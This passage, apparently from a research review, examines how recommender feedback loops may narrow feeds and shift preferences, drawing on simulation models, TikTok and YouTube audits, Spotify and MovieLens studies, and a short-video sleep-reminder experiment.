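If the system shows the same item every time, even a slight liking turns into a perfect match. If the affinity starts at 0.1, close to indifference, and η is 0.1, Dean and Morgenstern's formula gives an affinity of 0.25 after 10 showings, 0.74 after 25 and 0.996 after 50. An affinity that starts at −0.1 falls towards −1 at the same speed. If the person gradually becomes less impressionable, with η shrinking in proportion to the number of items seen, they still converge fully, but more slowly.

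This makes high ratings easy to obtain. The system only needs to find one item the person slightly likes and repeat it enough times, because the person's taste will shift toward it. Accurate predictions later would then be poor evidence that the system had understood the person at the start.

Dean and Morgenstern also show that the same person's preferences can stay nearly constant. Given the person's initial preferences and a varied enough catalogue, the system can recommend a mix of items whose effects on those preferences roughly cancel out. The outcome then depends on the mix as well as the person, whereas in the DeepMind paper's one-item example it depended only on the person.

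Several other models support the point about choice. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) study an algorithm that assumes preferences are fixed, although its users drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions it still learns what they like. But the more it shows what has already worked instead of trying other things, the more it can polarise their preferences.

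*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates users whose opinions affect how long they watch, and whose watch time affects how far their opinions move. Populations that started neutral polarised more easily than others, while those that were already polarised did not become more polarised. Viral content reduced polarisation, presumably because people with different opinions saw some of the same videos. Adding neutral content also reduced it when the catalogue contained only a few different stances.

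Davidson and Ye describe a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues in which a recommender made a single user's opinion more extreme. The recommender had only two articles to offer, one at each end of the debate, so the user had nothing moderate to read.

A varied catalogue can hold users' preferences steady, but the catalogue may change too, because creators notice what the system promotes. Lin, Jin and colleagues prove in *User-Creator Feature Dynamics in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* that if users drift towards what they see and creators adapt their work to win recommendations, their model always becomes polarised and gradually loses diversity.

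### Boredom and lost interest

Everyday experience suggests that people also get tired of things, which would push the loop in the other direction. Dean and Morgenstern cite research from 2003 indicating that users who get very similar recommendations become bored quickly. They describe boredom as a negative feedback loop, which their own model leaves out. In the simple rule with k, boredom corresponds to a negative k. More showings reduce the user's interest, so the user clicks less, and a system that learns from clicks starts recommending other things.

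Random noise in the user's interest does not stop the loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, added such noise to the DeepMind model with a positive δ. More noise made the loop slower, but they prove that it still grows without limit. The random changes cancel out over time, leaving the push from the clicks.

They then let people occasionally lose interest altogether. At each step there is a probability q that the interest resets to a fresh starting value, perhaps because the person has had enough, or because something else has come up in life. This is sufficient to stop the growth. For complete resets, average interest stays below:

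average δ × (1/q − 1)

The average δ in Khritankov and Pilkevich's simulations was 0.005. If people lose interest once in every 100 showings, the limit is about 0.5, which corresponds to a click probability of 62%. If they lose interest once in every 1,000 showings, the limit is about 5 and the click probability exceeds 99%. The loop is bounded in both cases, but its effect is mild only in the first. Khritankov and Pilkevich say researchers would have to estimate q from actual behaviour, but they did not do so themselves.

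It also matters whether people get bored with individual videos or with the theme they share. A viewer may tire of a video after one play and still want another on the same theme, and a short-video service has an almost endless supply of those. A theme can therefore take over a feed unless the viewer gets bored with the theme itself, which vulnerable viewers may be less likely to do. A casual viewer of diet videos probably moves on after a while, but someone with an eating disorder may not. In these models, that person would have a much lower q, or a positive k where most people have a negative one. This is a plausible reading of the mathematics, but none of the models tests it.

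### Fewer harmful choices or more clicks?

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a team from Cornell, Meta and Northeastern University, ask what happens to harm when preferences move. They assume that the platform never recommends harmful items at all. At each step the user either clicks on a recommendation or goes looking elsewhere, and harmful items are among the things the user may find there. The probability of harm is therefore:

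P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × the harmful share of what the user would choose elsewhere

If preferences are fixed, the harmful share is fixed too, and the platform can reduce harm only by attracting more clicks. With a harmful share of 20%, for example, raising the click probability from 70% to 80% cuts the probability of harm from 6% to 4%. Chee and colleagues prove that, in this case, showing the highest-scoring items both maximises clicks and minimises harm, so a company could add a heavy penalty for harm to its objective without changing its recommendations.

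Once preferences move, a harmless recommendation can have harmful effects. Suppose the item with the highest click probability closely resembles harmful material, and watching it raises the harmful share from 20% to 40%. If its click probability is 80%, the probability of harm is now 8%, which is 40% of the remaining 20%. An item with a 75% click probability that left the share at 20% would be safer despite its lower score, because the probability of harm would be 5%, or 20% of the remaining 25%.

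Chee and colleagues prove that one obvious fix can do arbitrarily badly. The fix is to let the user's preferences settle, measure them again, choose the top items for the new preferences, and repeat. At each round the system treats the latest preferences as fixed, so it picks the top items no matter how much weight it gives to harm. It responds to the last change in preferences but doesn't account for the next one, which its own choice will cause.

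Preferences in this model settle, at least under the conditions that Chee and colleagues identify, because each person has an inherent profile that keeps pulling them back. In their experiments, each step moved the user halfway towards a harmless film the user had chosen, and 15% of the way back towards the inherent profile. In one dimension, a person whose inherent profile is 0 and who always watches films located at 1 would settle at 0.5 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.77, which is still about three-quarters of the way to the films. This is the earlier rule with k = −0.65.

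Chee and colleagues tested their method on real film ratings, with 100 films and 100 users in each of five genres. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb rated it "severe" for violence, profanity or another of its parental-guidance categories. For science fiction, a policy that ignored changes in preferences got clicks 74.9% of the time and led to harmful choices 5.4% of the time. A policy that accounted for those changes got clicks 81.2% of the time and led to harmful choices 3.7% of the time. It also got the most clicks in three of the other four genres. In fantasy, it fell about one percentage point short on clicks and only tied for the lowest harm.

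In these experiments, reducing harm did not usually reduce clicks, but it did conflict with the standard practice of showing whatever scores highest now. Although the ratings came from real people, the researchers chose the rule for how tastes changed, and a severe rating for swearing is a weak proxy for content that makes an ill person worse.

### Do people's choices become more alike?

A loop can also change people's choices without changing what they want. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences stayed fixed. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item based on its appeal and its place in the list. In their formula, an item in second place counts for only 57% as much as it would in first place, so a user picks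 a first-place item worth 0.5 to them over a second-place item worth 0.8.

Algorithms trained on the resulting logs made users' choices more alike (homogenisation) without making users better off, and the effect was stronger when the algorithms retrained repeatedly. Some similarity is expected, since people with the same tastes will make the same choices if they get good advice, so the researchers included an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences for comparison. According to the summary in *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a software tool for such simulations, the loop homogenised behaviour more than ideal recommendations would have. The losses were also unequal, and users who got less out of the system tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like other people's.

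Later simulations suggest that homogenisation depends on the algorithm. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulated two more years, retraining the recommenders every month. They varied the share of purchases that followed a recommendation from none to all, and measured how much any two users' purchases overlapped. Compared with no reliance on recommendations, full reliance raised the average overlap by 110% with the LightGCN algorithm but lowered it by as much as 33% with NeuMF.

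NeuMF was also the most accurate of the algorithms they compared. In the DeepMind simulation, the perfectly informed oracle moved interests fastest. Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. An accurate recommender could move two people's interests far from where they began and still keep them apart by moving them in different directions.

In the same simulation, users who relied more on recommendations spread their purchases more evenly across the products they bought, while total demand usually became concentrated on fewer products. A follow-up study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), found that the apparent gain in individual diversity came from comparing only the final results. When the researchers followed each simulated population from month to month, individual diversity fell under all eight algorithms. Users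 who relied more on recommendations started with more varied purchases, but their diversity still declined.

The decline occurred at every simulated level of reliance, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. So some of the narrowing probably comes from the simulation's rule for unassisted choices, which takes 40% of the options from the user's past favourites. The measure also captures how evenly people divide their consumption among the items they have tried, so it can improve without anyone trying anything new. Barlacchi and colleagues point to an example in their music data.

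The 2026 study used both Amazon purchases and listening histories from the music service Last.fm, and the results differed. On Amazon, three algorithms more than doubled the overlap between users as reliance on recommendations rose from none to full. On Last.fm, where 366 listeners had more than 9,000 artists to choose from, the largest increase was about 15%, and one algorithm slightly reduced the overlap. In both cases, demand became concentrated on popular items fastest at the beginning of the two simulated years, then more slowly, and the concentration seemed to approach a ceiling.

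### What the models take for granted about people

These models' results differ mostly because of what they assume about users. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that people always react more strongly than predicted, so their loop has no stable resting point. Chee and colleagues' loop settles because they give everyone an inherent profile to return to. Chaney and colleagues assume that tastes do not change. They acknowledge that mood affects what people want but treat the effect as small, which may be reasonable for choosing a film but is much less so for someone going through a depression.

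The researchers mostly chose the numbers for these rules themselves, and did not estimate δ, γ, η or q by observing how people's wishes changed after seeing something. Several studies take their starting points from real ratings and purchases, but as Chee and colleagues note about their own data, it is impossible to tell from such records how a person would have reacted to different recommendations. The models of changing preferences also don't tie a step to any measured length of time. Ten showings at a k of 0.1 could describe an evening on TikTok or several months of occasional viewing, which would call for very different responses.

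Field experiments can help establish whether preferences change at all, but an average value of k can hide a vulnerable minority, just as average satisfaction can. Suppose 97 users out of 100 have a k of −0.1, the other three have a k of 0.1, and all of them start with an interest of 0.5 in some harmful theme. After 20 showings, average interest would have fallen to 0.16, and a platform watching the average would conclude that users were losing interest in the theme, even though the three users with a positive k would by then be clicking on it 97% of the time.

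## Do feeds narrow around what a person lingers on?

Mathematical models show how a loop could narrow a feed, but only records of what platforms show people can establish whether it happens. The activist Eli Pariser made the idea famous in 2011 as the "filter bubble". In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser described it as a personal universe of information that automated filters build from whatever each user is most likely to click on. He began looking into the subject after reading that Google personalised everyone's search results. When he and a friend compared results, the two sets were almost entirely different.

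Part of the claim is a value judgement, because Pariser also argued that people need to know about things they would rarely click on. The rest can be tested. As a system collects more data on people's behaviour, each person's feed should become less varied, and different people's feeds should have less in common. If personalisation is responsible, feeds should also narrow more than they would if people chose for themselves. One of these predictions can hold without the others. If a service showed everyone the same hundred hits, feeds would be narrow but not personal, and someone who only ever searched for chess would see little variety even without a recommender.

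### A week of food or gaming on TikTok

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025; published in EPJ Data Science in 2026) measured how quickly a feed fills with videos about one interest. The researchers ran 42 automated accounts between June and August 2024, most of them for about a week and 3,000 videos. Some were set up to favor gaming, some food and some both. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to classify it as matching the account's assigned interest or not. The account replayed matching videos one to three times, liked them and followed their creators. It skipped other videos after 5% to 10% of their length.

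A statistical test then located the point in each run where matching videos became much more common.

| Interest | Average number of videos before the rise | Matching share of all videos | Correlation between matching share and variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% | −0.92 |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% | −0.80 |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% | −0.71 |

In most runs the rise came within 200 videos, which the researchers equate to about an hour and a half of browsing. To test whether this was amplification, they compared the feeds with baselines that included the feeds of accounts with the other interest. Food made up 2.3% to 3.6% of the videos in the first five gaming accounts' feeds, compared with more than half in the food accounts' feeds.

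The TikTok feeds did not narrow completely, however. About a third of the videos remained unrelated even for the gaming accounts, whereas the share of sad videos in the invented example kept climbing towards 100%. After an unrelated video, the next one was about gaming 67% of the time, and after a gaming video the figure was 68.4%. Gaming videos therefore arrived at a nearly constant high rate rather than in long unbroken runs. The calculation behind these figures assumes that the rate had settled, so it cannot prove this, and Baumann and colleagues leave open whether running the accounts for longer would have shown further growth.

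Gaming also crowded out food. For the accounts with both interests, the researchers' model put gaming at 49% of the feed and food at 18%, although the accounts treated the two kinds of video identically. Food could fill half a feed when it was an account's only interest. The audit cannot distinguish between three possible explanations: TikTok may have more gaming videos to offer, its software may recognise them more easily, or other users may engage with them more.

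The last column of the table shows variety, which the team measured by dividing the number of different hashtags an account was shown by the total number of hashtags. Accounts with more matching videos were shown fewer new hashtags. Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because gaming videos tend to share hashtags, so a feed with more of them repeats more hashtags. Matching videos were also longer and had fewer likes than the rest, so the accounts were moving away from widely popular videos and towards more specialised ones.

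The accounts always combined replays with likes and follows, so the experiment does not show what lingering alone would have done. They also used TikTok through a web browser, and Mosnar and colleagues later found that most of their own accounts' likes and follows were missing from the data TikTok held. If the same happened here, replays accounted for more of the effect than the design suggests.

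### The same behaviour, a different topic

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) compared cooking, a popular and harmless topic, with four divisive ones: the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics. Each of the study's 68 accounts spent a day searching for its assigned topic and watching the results. For the next nine to 15 days, the accounts scrolled through the For You feed, where they watched videos on their topic in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped everything else.

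TikTok personalised the feed much more strongly for cooking than for the divisive topics, except US politics. Feeds shifted towards neutral material for accounts with an interest in vaccines or climate change. The share of left-leaning videos gradually rose in the politics accounts' feeds, whereas several earlier audits had found a drift to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the difference.

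So an account can give TikTok the same signals about two topics and get a narrow feed for only one of them. This could happen because TikTok has few videos on the other topic, or because it deliberately limits how often it recommends them. An audit of cooking videos is poor evidence of how TikTok recommends videos on self-harm or dieting, and those topics need their own audits.

Two audits of YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, tested the effect of watch time and seem to contradict each other. In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), accounts that varied their viewing time according to simulated interest got less diverse recommendations that stayed closer to the topic than accounts that watched every video for the same short time. The effect was stronger for broad themes such as Russia or China than for narrower ones such as the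 war in Ukraine. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) compared viewing times of three seconds, 15 seconds and the full length, and found that relevance to the starting topic fell almost to zero at the next video in all three cases.

The audits may disagree because their designs differed. A recommender can learn from watch time only if it varies between videos. If an account watches every video for 15 seconds, or watches every video to the end, its watch time doesn't distinguish the topic from anything else. Watch time does distinguish them when a person pauses on certain videos and flicks past the others, and it did for the accounts in the first audit.

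### What scripted accounts leave out

Test-account audits are useful because researchers know everything each account has done. If two accounts differ only in what they watch, any consistent difference between their feeds must come from what they watched. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, points out that automated accounts can reveal a platform's starting assumptions, which real users' activity obscures. Researchers can also expose test accounts to material that it would be wrong to show a person.

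The feeds of two new accounts may still diverge by chance. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reduces this problem on TikTok's mobile app by cloning accounts. The researchers build up a history on one account, duplicate it and then treat the copies differently, so they can compare accounts that share the same earlier history.

Even cloned accounts don't behave like people. A food account in Baumann and colleagues' study responded to recipes in the same way however many it had seen. A person might have tired of recipes on the second day and skipped them, which would have shifted the feed to other topics, or might have put the phone down or searched for something new. In the models of feedback loops, this kind of boredom determines whether the loop settles, but a script doesn't simulate boredom unless someone programs it to. Test accounts can therefore exaggerate narrowing. They can also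 understate it, because a person in distress may replay a video repeatedly or search for more like it, and few scripts do either.

Platforms also try to remove automated accounts. Baumann and colleagues tried to run accounts with no interests as a neutral baseline, but TikTok detected and removed them. Pecher and colleagues lost no accounts.

### What real viewing histories contain

In a data donation, real users hand over their platform histories, which European privacy law entitles them to request. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used histories from 347 TikTok users and analysed the first 1,000 recommendations for each of the 220 who had at least that many.

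A history lists the videos but not why TikTok chose them, so the researchers had to infer the reasons. They counted a video as personalised if it met at least one of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag or a creator with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end. To find out how many videos would meet a condition by chance, they shuffled videos between users and applied the same test.

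A little over half of the real recommendations counted as personalised, compared with 20% in the shuffled histories and 31% in the feeds of five automated accounts that acted at random. Allowing for accidental matches, Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok chose 30% to 50% of the videos based on people's interests. They get the lower figure by subtracting 20 percentage points from 50%, which makes it slightly too low. If p is the personalised share and a fifth of the other videos match by accident, the observed share is p + 0.2 × (1 − p). For an observed 50%, p is 37.5%.

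The study gives some support to Pariser's second prediction, that different people's feeds should have less in common. The researchers took each video that counted as personalised and placed it at the same point in other users' histories. On average, it would not have counted as personalised in 83% of those histories, so the personalised videos were mostly specific to the person who got them.

The first prediction has less support. The personalised share stopped rising after about 100 videos and stayed roughly level up to the thousandth. The test accounts' feeds also changed quickly and then seemed to level off. But a feed could become less varied even if its personalised share stayed the same. For example, half of the videos could match someone's past behaviour in both January and June, while the matches shrank from ten subjects to one.

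The study also compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds with the quarter who had the least. Users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos and followed the creators of 30%, against 3% and 2% for those with the least. The difference in viewing was smaller, as they watched 93% of the average video, against 84%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows drive personalisation most. This reasoning is partly circular, because they used likes and follows as criteria for counting a video as personalised. The result is therefore weak evidence against Mosnar and colleagues' finding that watching matters most.

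Donated histories also have gaps. Of the 4.9 million videos in the full collection, about 800,000 had no usable description because the video had been deleted or the account made private. If harmful videos disappear more often than others, the remaining data makes feeds look safer than they were. Donors are also self-selected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) note that such studies are expensive, intrusive and dependent on people's willingness to take part. People who are ashamed of their viewing history have a reason to keep it private, and their feeds may be the ones that matter most. A donated history also can't show what TikTok would have recommended if the same person had behaved differently.

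### Narrower than what?

Two older studies addressed the causal part of Pariser's claim and reached different answers. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) studied MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, using 17 years of data, according to Communications of the ACM. MovieLens users rate films deliberately, so the site learns from explicit signals.

According to GroupLens, the research group that runs the site, the researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings and any from the following three months, then divided the rest into blocks of ten. They compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any. They used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films were in content.

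Recommendations became slightly narrower over time, as Pariser would have predicted. The range of films people rated also narrowed, but less among those who took the recommendations. People's own habits apparently narrowed their choices more than the recommendations did. However, users decided for themselves whether to take the recommendations, and those who did may simply have been more curious about films.

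Random assignment removes that objection. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had not streamed a podcast on the service before. For two weeks in 2019, the experiment varied ten podcast suggestions on the app's home screen. One group saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country. The other group saw podcasts chosen by a neural network that used each person's music listening and demographic details.

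| Measure | Effect of personalised suggestions |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% |
| Variety of categories within one listener's streams | −11.51% |
| Differences between listeners | +5.96% |

Both of Pariser's predictions about feeds held for what people played. The researchers measured the variety in each person's listening by Shannon entropy, which is zero for someone who listens to a single category and rises as listening spreads across more categories. The 11.5% fall is roughly equivalent to moving from an equal split between comedy and news to a 70:30 split, so the effect was noticeable but far from confining people to one category.

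The figure for individual variety covers only people who streamed something, and personalisation changed who did. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either condition, and their variety fell too. Listening that began elsewhere in the app, where the suggestions did not appear, also became 3.31% less varied.

The Spotify experiment had no feedback loop. The suggestions stayed the same for two weeks and disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast. One round of personalisation was enough to narrow what people heard, but the experiment cannot show whether further rounds would have narrowed it more.

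Observational evidence from Spotify also suggests narrowing. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, found that listening through recommendations was associated with less variety, and that people whose listening became more diverse did so by relying less on recommendations. This doesn't establish that recommendations reduce variety, because people who want familiar music may also prefer to let the app choose.

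By contrast, Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual variety unchanged or increased it, but made purchases more concentrated across all customers. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* also describes a 2024 audit of Twitter's friend suggestions, in which automated accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks than accounts that used them.

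Much of this disagreement arises because the studies compared recommendations with different alternatives. The Spotify team compared personalised suggestions with a list of popular podcasts, which tends to be mixed. The MovieLens team compared recommendations with people's unaided choices, which can be very repetitive. Users of TikTok's For You feed never pick from a list, so neither comparison fits it closely.

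### A trait that nobody asked the system to find

A feed can narrow around a trait as well as a topic. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) examines how this happens in "Who to follow", X's feature for suggesting accounts. The system behind it gives every account a vector of 256 numbers, and accounts that behave alike get similar vectors. People who follow the same party's politicians often follow the same journalists and campaigners, so accounts with similar politics can get similar vectors even though the data doesn't label any account "left" or "right".

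X keeps the vectors to itself, so the researchers reconstructed an approximation. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser extension that recorded more than 2.5 million suggestions. X had published the formula that scores a possible link between two accounts:

score = (vector of the user + vector of the relationship) · vector of the other account

The relationship here is either "follows" or "receives as a suggestion". A computer adjusted the vectors of 26,509 accounts until the formula matched the recorded suggestions and follows as closely as possible. Given one account that X had suggested and one that it had not, the reconstruction ranked the suggested one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

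Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked for a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the 256 numbers, that ranked accounts in the same order as existing estimates of their left-right position. They had these estimates for 8,249 accounts. The best direction had a correlation of 0.887 with them, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.848 for interest in news, 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender. Because combining 256 numbers will produce some correlation by chance, they also shuffled the political scores 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.887.

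The 0.887 still needs some caution because the two measures share some of their data. The political estimates come from which members of parliament an account follows, and the reconstruction also drew on who follows whom. The volunteers who answered a survey also tended to be left-leaning men over 35. When the researchers repeated the reconstruction using only the left-leaning volunteers, the new vectors accounted for 61% of the variation in the original ones, compared with 85% when they reran it on the full data, so the exact geometry depends on who donated. There is stronger evidence that follows and suggestions contain enough information to place people politically.

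The political direction also affected what the reconstructed system recommended. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti removed it, then kept finding and removing other directions that tracked left-right position until none remained. They then generated 50 suggestions for each account. The political spread of the suggestions increased by nearly half a standard deviation, while the topics that the suggested accounts posted about stayed almost the same. Removing left-right position changed the suggestions more than removing any other trait they tried. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found a matching pattern on X during the 2024 US election. Left- and right-leaning test accounts mostly got recommendations from their own side, and balanced accounts got a fairly even mix.

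Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used data on follows and suggestions rather than viewing time, and they did not look for depression or eating disorders. But any other trait that leads people to behave alike could also be represented by a direction in the vectors. Removing that direction in this way requires estimating the trait for thousands of users, so a platform that wanted to stop its recommender from using people's mental health would first have to estimate which users were ill.

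## Do recommendations change what people want or believe?

A feed can narrow around a topic whether or not the person watching has changed. Suppose someone watches three cycling videos a day in January and 12 a day in June. The recommender may have found an interest that was there all along, or its suggestions may have created one. The total does not settle the matter, because it depends on two things:

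videos watched = videos shown × share of them watched

If the feed contained 10 cycling videos a day in January and 40 in June, and the person watched 30% of them both times, a constant taste would explain the increase in viewing. If the feed contained 20 in June and the person watched 60% of them, a growing interest seems more likely, but the system may only have become better at choosing cycling videos. Economists call it an identification problem when several explanations fit the same data, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

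Recommendations may also affect what people learn about their own tastes, which falls between finding a taste and creating one. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a paper in economic theory, starts from the premise that people often have to experience something before they know whether they value it. What they learn therefore depends on what they get to try. If two things always come together, a person who is pleasantly surprised may think better of the wrong one. For instance, a viewer whose feed always pairs diet advice with a likeable presenter may credit the advice for enjoyment that came from the presenter.

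In a Netflix experiment described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, they replaced some of each group's recommendations with titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. Because the groups were random, any systematic difference in what they then watched must come from the recommendations. But that difference doesn't have to reflect a change in taste, since people also watch more of what is easier to find. Showing preference drift requires further evidence, such as an effect that continues after the recommendations stop, though even that can mislead.

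### A reminder to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the results of a campaign against late-night viewing that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos for these users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so nobody got more than one boosted reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the rest, all active on the first day.

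During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These figures are averages over the whole campaign group, although only 18.5% of it received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Dividing the effects by this difference of 16.2 percentage points gives an estimated increase of about 93% in late-night use and 13.5% in total use among people who got a reminder because of the boost. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip on a platform where the average user gets about 400 videos a day, and it needs replication.

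The effect also continued after the platform removed the bonus. The table compares the two groups week by week. Week 0 is the campaign, and its figures differ slightly from those above because they come from weekly rather than daily data.

| Week | Difference in total use | Difference in use between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.1% | +13.8% |
| 1 | +0.9% | +6.9% |
| 4 | +0.9% | +5.0% |
| 6 | +0.9% | +4.8% |
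| 8 | not distinguishable from zero | +3.6% |

Late-night use was still higher when the measurements ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what they call forced exploration. In their model, θ is a user's liking for a kind of content, m is the system's estimate of that liking, and both lie between 0 and 1. The system gives this content a share of the feed equal to m. If m is too low, the user sees little of the content and has few chances to show an interest in it. Changing the recommendations also carries a penalty, so the system ignores small changes in its estimate.

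Suppose that the true value θ is 0.6, the system's estimate m is 0.2, and the system changes the feed only when its estimate moves by more than 0.1. An ordinary week of data moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards θ, to 0.24, so the feed stays the same. The more informative data from a campaign week move it halfway, to 0.4. The system then raises the content's share of the feed from 0.2 to 0.4, and the share stays there after the campaign ends. Match quality in the model is one minus the squared gap between θ and that share, so it rises from 0.84 to 0.96, and viewing rises with it.

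### Did the system learn, or did the users change?

The model assumes that people's tastes, θ, never change, so it cannot be evidence that they stayed the same. That evidence has to come from the platform's records, which Luo and colleagues tested in several ways.

They first checked for effects where there should have been none. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign used it no more than similar people in the control group. The campaign also had no detectable effect on how much people watched live streams, which the short-video ranking does not select. If the celebrities had made people like the platform more in general, live viewing should have risen too.

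The mix of content in the feed did change. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations that were for games was 3.9% larger in the campaign group than in the control group, and the share for books was 2.4% smaller. These differences are relative. For games, the difference is equivalent to an increase from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. The categories that gained tended to be ones already common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. Since the platform decides what to recommend, these differences are direct evidence that it treated the two groups differently.

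The share of offered videos that people watched rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to how closely the category was linked to celebrities. If the reminders had simply worked as advertisements for celebrities, the share should have risen particularly for celebrity-related videos. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had become better at picking videos within each category.

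Their last test provides weaker evidence. They predicted that the system would learn most about users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because it would already have firm estimates for the others. Recommendations of celebrity videos rose most for that group, by 1.7%, and did not rise for users who had received the most. However, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

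Together the tests favour the explanation that the system learned. If the platform's stored estimates changed, a person with the same tastes could keep watching more because the feed was different. But the experiment did not measure what people wanted, and Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out a stronger general attachment to the platform. Habit is another possible explanation, because someone who stayed up until three every night for a week may find it hard to stop. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of rearranging viewing across 38 categories.

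The rearrangement may have a simpler cause, however. The platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, so people who spend more time on the app at 3 a.m. will get more of whatever it recommends at that hour, even if it has learned nothing new about them. Games also gained far more than celebrity entertainment, whose share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign. This fits poorly with the explanation that the system mainly discovered an unmet demand for celebrities.

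Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as better matching between users and content. Their model assumes that more viewing can only come from a better match, so this interpretation follows from the model's assumptions. The platform had launched the campaign because it considered late-night use unhealthy, and the researchers did not measure sleep, satisfaction or regret. In the two-selves model, videos that keep people watching after they have had enough would also lengthen sessions. Luo and colleagues leave open how the outcome affected users' welfare.

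One of its supplementary results suggests that the overall rise in late-night use came from people who were already using the app at night. Among people who had not done so in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the campaign group, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. The reminder may have slightly reduced late-night use among people who didn't need it, while the people it was meant for stayed on the app longer.

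### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Experiments with predicted ratings provide more direct evidence that a recommendation can alter what people report liking. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes three laboratory experiments on anchoring, the tendency for a number people have just seen to influence their own estimates. In two of the experiments, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the predicted ratings that the researchers had shown them. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on how to display ratings, reports that recommendations influence economic behaviour as well as ratings.

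These experiments have an advantage over viewing logs, because everyone could watch the same programme while only the number on the screen differed. They also suggest another feedback loop, in which a system predicts four stars, shows the prediction and then collects a rating close to four. The rating appears to confirm the prediction, even though the prediction influenced it.

But a rating given straight after a programme may reflect uncertainty about how to use the scale more than a change in taste, and the person may have forgotten the number by the following week. The finding is also hard to apply to a feed like TikTok's, which doesn't tell viewers how much the system expects them to enjoy a video.

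*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a newer, longer experiment in which Liang and Willemsen followed four randomly formed groups of Spotify users for six weeks. The groups used versions of a music exploration tool that differed in how much they personalised recommendations and how they presented them visually. The survey reports a residual change in the users' listening profiles, which comes closer to showing preference drift than a single rating does. But a listening profile records behaviour, and people may return to an artist because they now know the name, even if their taste hasn't changed.

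### What happens to political opinions

Political attitudes are easier to study than tastes because researchers can ask people about their beliefs without looking at what they watched. Many of the experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers often ask people to rate their feelings towards each party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

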